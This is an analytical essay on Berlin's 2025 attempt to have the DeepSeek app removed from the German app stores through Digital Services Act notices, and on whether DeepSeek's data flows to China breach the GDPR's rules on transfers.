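By the spring of 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, had concluded that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China unlawfully. When the company did not change its practices, her office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online intermediaries, including app stores. Both companies refused to block it. Berlin's claim that DeepSeek breaks the GDPR's rules on data transfers is better founded than its main critic allows, but reporting the app to Apple and Google was a weak way to enforce those rules.

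### From a request to DeepSeek to a report to the app stores

On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop the transfers to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data to third countries. Matussek reported for Bloomberg, in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*, that DeepSeek ignored the request. But the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit wrote in her annual report for 2025 that DeepSeek refused it. Kamp also said in June that DeepSeek had given her office no convincing evidence that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU. DeepSeek therefore seems to have answered at some point, but it did none of the three things she asked for.

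On 27 June the commissioner sent notices to Apple Distribution International, which operates the App Store, and Google Ireland, which operates Google Play. According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), her office had coordinated the notices with the authorities of three other German states, Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. It had also informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany. But both recipients are Irish companies, so the Irish regulator and the European Commission are mainly responsible for supervising them under the DSA.

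Matussek reported that Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not enforce the penalty in China. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that fines are the normal response to GDPR breaches and that blocking an app would be new.

Kamp was probably right that she could not have collected the money, but this is a less persuasive reason for issuing no formal decision at all. Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, her office could have ordered DeepSeek to suspend the data flows, but Berlin's public documents mention only a request. By late June, it could have sent an order to the company's new representative in Vienna. DeepSeek might have ignored that too, but the order would have set out the facts and legal reasoning in a decision that DeepSeek could challenge in court. If the order had stood, Apple and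 Google would have had a much stronger basis for acting than an allegation.

### How the DSA handles reports of illegal content

Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services to let anyone report content they consider illegal. Kamp's office needed no special power over Apple and Google to report the app, and its notices had the same formal status as an ordinary user's.

The sender of a notice must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location online, such as a web address. The sender must normally also give a name and email address, and state in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The platform does not have to remove anything, but it must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and objective way, and tell the sender its decision and how to contest it.

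Article 6 of the DSA, its rule on liability, puts pressure on the platform. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content it stores for others as long as it does not know about it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove or block the content or lose this protection. A notice counts as giving the platform that knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

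Berlin's notices probably did not meet this condition. Lawyers disagree about what counts as a transfer, and whether one took place here depends on DeepSeek's contracts with other companies. Losing their protection would not by itself have made Apple and Google liable. Someone would still have had to show that another law makes an app store responsible for what a chatbot company does with its users' data.

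An order under Article 9 is a much stronger tool. The court or administrative authority issuing it must state the legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, and say how the platform and the provider of the content can challenge the order. The platform must report whether and when it complied. But the power to issue such an order must come from another EU or national law, not from the DSA itself.

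If a platform rejects a notice, the sender can complain free of charge through the platform's internal complaint system under Article 20. The platform must accept complaints for at least six months after its decision and may not decide them using software alone. Under Article 21, the sender can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, so Apple and Google could keep the app in their stores even if they lost.

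### Both stores kept the app

By August 2025, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, while Apple had not yet answered the commissioner, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused, according to the annual report of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. In the report, she announced that her office would complain under Article 20 and set out its case again. If the stores still did nothing, her office might start a dispute settlement procedure under Article 21.

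There is no public sign of an outcome. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* ends with the notices of 27 June 2025, but it omits even the two refusals, so it is poor evidence on whether Berlin filed the complaints. Christakis and Raj report that the app was still available in both German stores at the end of January 2026.

### Does DeepSeek transfer data to China?

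Berlin accuses DeepSeek of breaching Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires appropriate safeguards for transfers of personal data to third countries without an adequacy decision. The accusation fails if there is no transfer. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that DeepSeek's ordinary collection of data is not a transfer, because users' data goes straight to servers in China and no company in the EU handles it on the way.

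The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set out three criteria, all of which a data flow must meet to count as a transfer. The criteria use the GDPR's terms "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used, and "processor", a company that handles the data on a controller's behalf, such as a hosting provider.

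| Part of the test | From a user to DeepSeek | From DeepSeek to a Chinese processor |
|---|---|---|
| A controller or processor that is subject to the GDPR for this processing exports the data. | No. The user is neither. | Yes. The GDPR applies to DeepSeek under Article 3(2). |
| The exporter sends the data, or makes it available, to another controller or processor. | No. DeepSeek collects it directly from the user. | Yes, if the processor is a separate company. |
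| The recipient is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR applies to it. | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a transfer? | No | Yes |

Christakis is right that Chapter V does not apply to the data that users send to DeepSeek. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, a woman in Italy who types her name and address into the website of a foreign clothing company that targets the EU. She hands over her data herself, so nobody exports it and Chapter V does not apply. The same is true of a private user in Germany who types into DeepSeek's app.

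In a variation on this example, the EDPB has the clothing company hire a processor outside the European Economic Area to help with its orders. The company makes a transfer when it passes Maria's data to that processor. A company outside Europe that comes under the GDPR through Article 3(2) must follow Chapter V when it sends data to a recipient "in the same or another third country". So DeepSeek makes a transfer when it gives European users' data to a Chinese hosting company, even though both are in China.

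This answers Christakis's objection as far as Berlin relies on the processors. Kamp's office had already mentioned "Chinese data processors" in its June press release. Christakis quotes the phrase and accepts that DeepSeek may make some transfers to third parties, but he still relies on the EDPB's example, in which there is no processor. Berlin makes its argument clearer in its annual report, where it writes that DeepSeek could not show that data remained adequately protected when passed to Chinese processors.

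The facts are harder to establish, because Berlin has not publicly named any of these processors. The best public evidence is the South Korean regulator's finding that prompts went to Volcano Engine. According to Christakis and Raj, DeepSeek said this was for cloud services, security and the user interface. But the regulator was investigating the Korean service, and DeepSeek had stopped these transfers almost four weeks before Berlin's request.

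DeepSeek's privacy policy does not settle whether storing European users' data in China is a transfer either. It describes the storage as possibly "a direct provision of your personal data to us or a transfer". If DeepSeek stores the data on its own servers, run by its own staff, the EDPB would treat the storage as internal processing, not a transfer. If it rents cloud storage from another company, it makes a transfer. Sharing data between DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing could also be a transfer, because companies in the same group can be separate controllers or processors.

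A court could also reject the EDPB's reading. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EDPB itself acknowledged that the law was uncertain and that there was little case law. Article 44 of the GDPR mentions onward transfers from one third country to "another third country", but not data that stays in the same one. Under the EDPB's reading, DeepSeek could avoid Chapter V by running all its own servers, even though its users' data would be no safer from the Chinese state.

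Even a company that wanted to comply would have had trouble finding a suitable contract. The European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses are for recipients whose processing is not subject to the GDPR, but a processor that helps DeepSeek serve people in Europe may be subject to it. The Commission was still preparing clauses for such recipients when the EDPB adopted its guidelines in February 2023.

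### Duties that apply without a transfer

DeepSeek would gain little from winning the argument about transfers. The EDPB stresses that a controller must comply with the rest of the GDPR wherever it processes data, and must take into account the risk of excessive government access. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risks. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing begins, and Article 48 restricts what data a company may hand over when a foreign court or authority demands it. The EDPB adds that, even without a transfer, a controller may have to conclude that it cannot lawfully process data in a particular country.

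Berlin could therefore have challenged the storage in China without relying on Chapter V, as the Garante did when it based its objection on Article 32. There is also evidence of poor security unrelated to Chinese law. Christakis notes that in January 2025 the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys. An authority that relied on security could still impose a fine up to the higher maximum, because security is also one of the basic principles in Article 5, and breaches of those principles carry that maximum.

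Christakis sees some progress on users' rights. He writes that the current policy gives EU users a right to opt out of training and that the terms of use mention a setting for this, although he and Raj elsewhere found no clear opt-out. He found no similar progress on data storage. DeepSeek had not offered to keep European users' data outside China or explained what access the Chinese authorities might have to it.

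### Should app stores decide?

Christakis also objects to Berlin's use of the DSA, regardless of who is right about transfers. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, a summary of his article, he argues that notices push Apple and Google into judging complex privacy disputes. He also fears that these notices, though not binding, could split the EU's single market, because one country might treat an app as illegal while another accepts it.

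The wording of the DSA supports Berlin. It defines illegal content as information that breaks any EU or national law, whatever the law's subject, in itself or in relation to an activity such as providing a service. An app store's listing for a service that breaks the GDPR can fit this definition. Platforms also regularly have to judge legality, for example when they receive notices about pirated films or counterfeit goods.

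Those notices are usually much easier to check. Apple can compare a pirated film with the original, but it can't inspect DeepSeek's hosting contracts. Google also has a conflict of interest, because it offers its own chatbot, Gemini. It kept DeepSeek's app, but if it had removed it, a system in which Google decides whether a rival's product is legal would be hard to trust.

The worry that such notices could split the single market is weaker. Each authority could already act separately against DeepSeek under the GDPR, and the Italian ban was five months old when Berlin sent its notices. Binding orders could also split the market, because Article 9 of the DSA limits their territorial reach to what is strictly necessary.

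Christakis proposes that authorities use the GDPR's own powers against companies that have an EU base or cooperate. For companies that have no EU base and don't cooperate, he would allow a binding Article 9 order to the platform as a last resort. He cites Clearview AI as an example of the problem. Several European authorities have fined the American facial recognition company but have struggled to collect the money.

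An Article 9 order would be better than a notice because Apple, Google and DeepSeek could challenge it in court. But Berlin probably lacked the power to issue one. The GDPR gives authorities corrective powers over controllers and processors, and an app store is neither with respect to the prompts people type into DeepSeek. Unless German law provides that power, legislators would have to create it before anyone could use Christakis's last resort in a case like this.

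The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) offer only limited help. Their stated aim is to clarify how the two laws apply when platforms themselves process personal data under the DSA, for example while detecting and removing illegal content, whereas Berlin was dealing with a GDPR breach by an app's maker. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the DSA leaves the GDPR unaffected, but this does not settle what an app store should do about someone else's breach.

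The draft guidelines make orders more useful to a platform than notices in one respect. A platform can rely on a legal obligation as its GDPR basis for processing personal data to carry out an authority's order, but it must first check that the order meets the DSA's requirements, according to BCLP's *The EU Digital Services Act through a GDPR lens*. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*, and they may differ from the draft.

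The EU Court of Justice's recent *Russmedia* judgment may let people bring some GDPR claims against platforms without using the DSA's notice system. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* gives the example of a politician who asks a social network to remove a false post about her. The judgment would probably not help Berlin, because the personal data in dispute is in DeepSeek's systems, not in anything Apple or Google publishes.

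In its annual report, Kamp's office defends the notices as a "pragmatic" way to deal with serious data protection breaches by combining the EU's digital laws. Berlin could send them without new powers or DeepSeek's cooperation, but they left the decision to Apple and Google, which risked little by refusing. Christakis and Raj see both promise and risk in the approach. It would be more promising if an authority first issued a reasoned order against the app's maker and attached it to the notice, so that the app store did not have to work out for itself whether the maker had broken the law.
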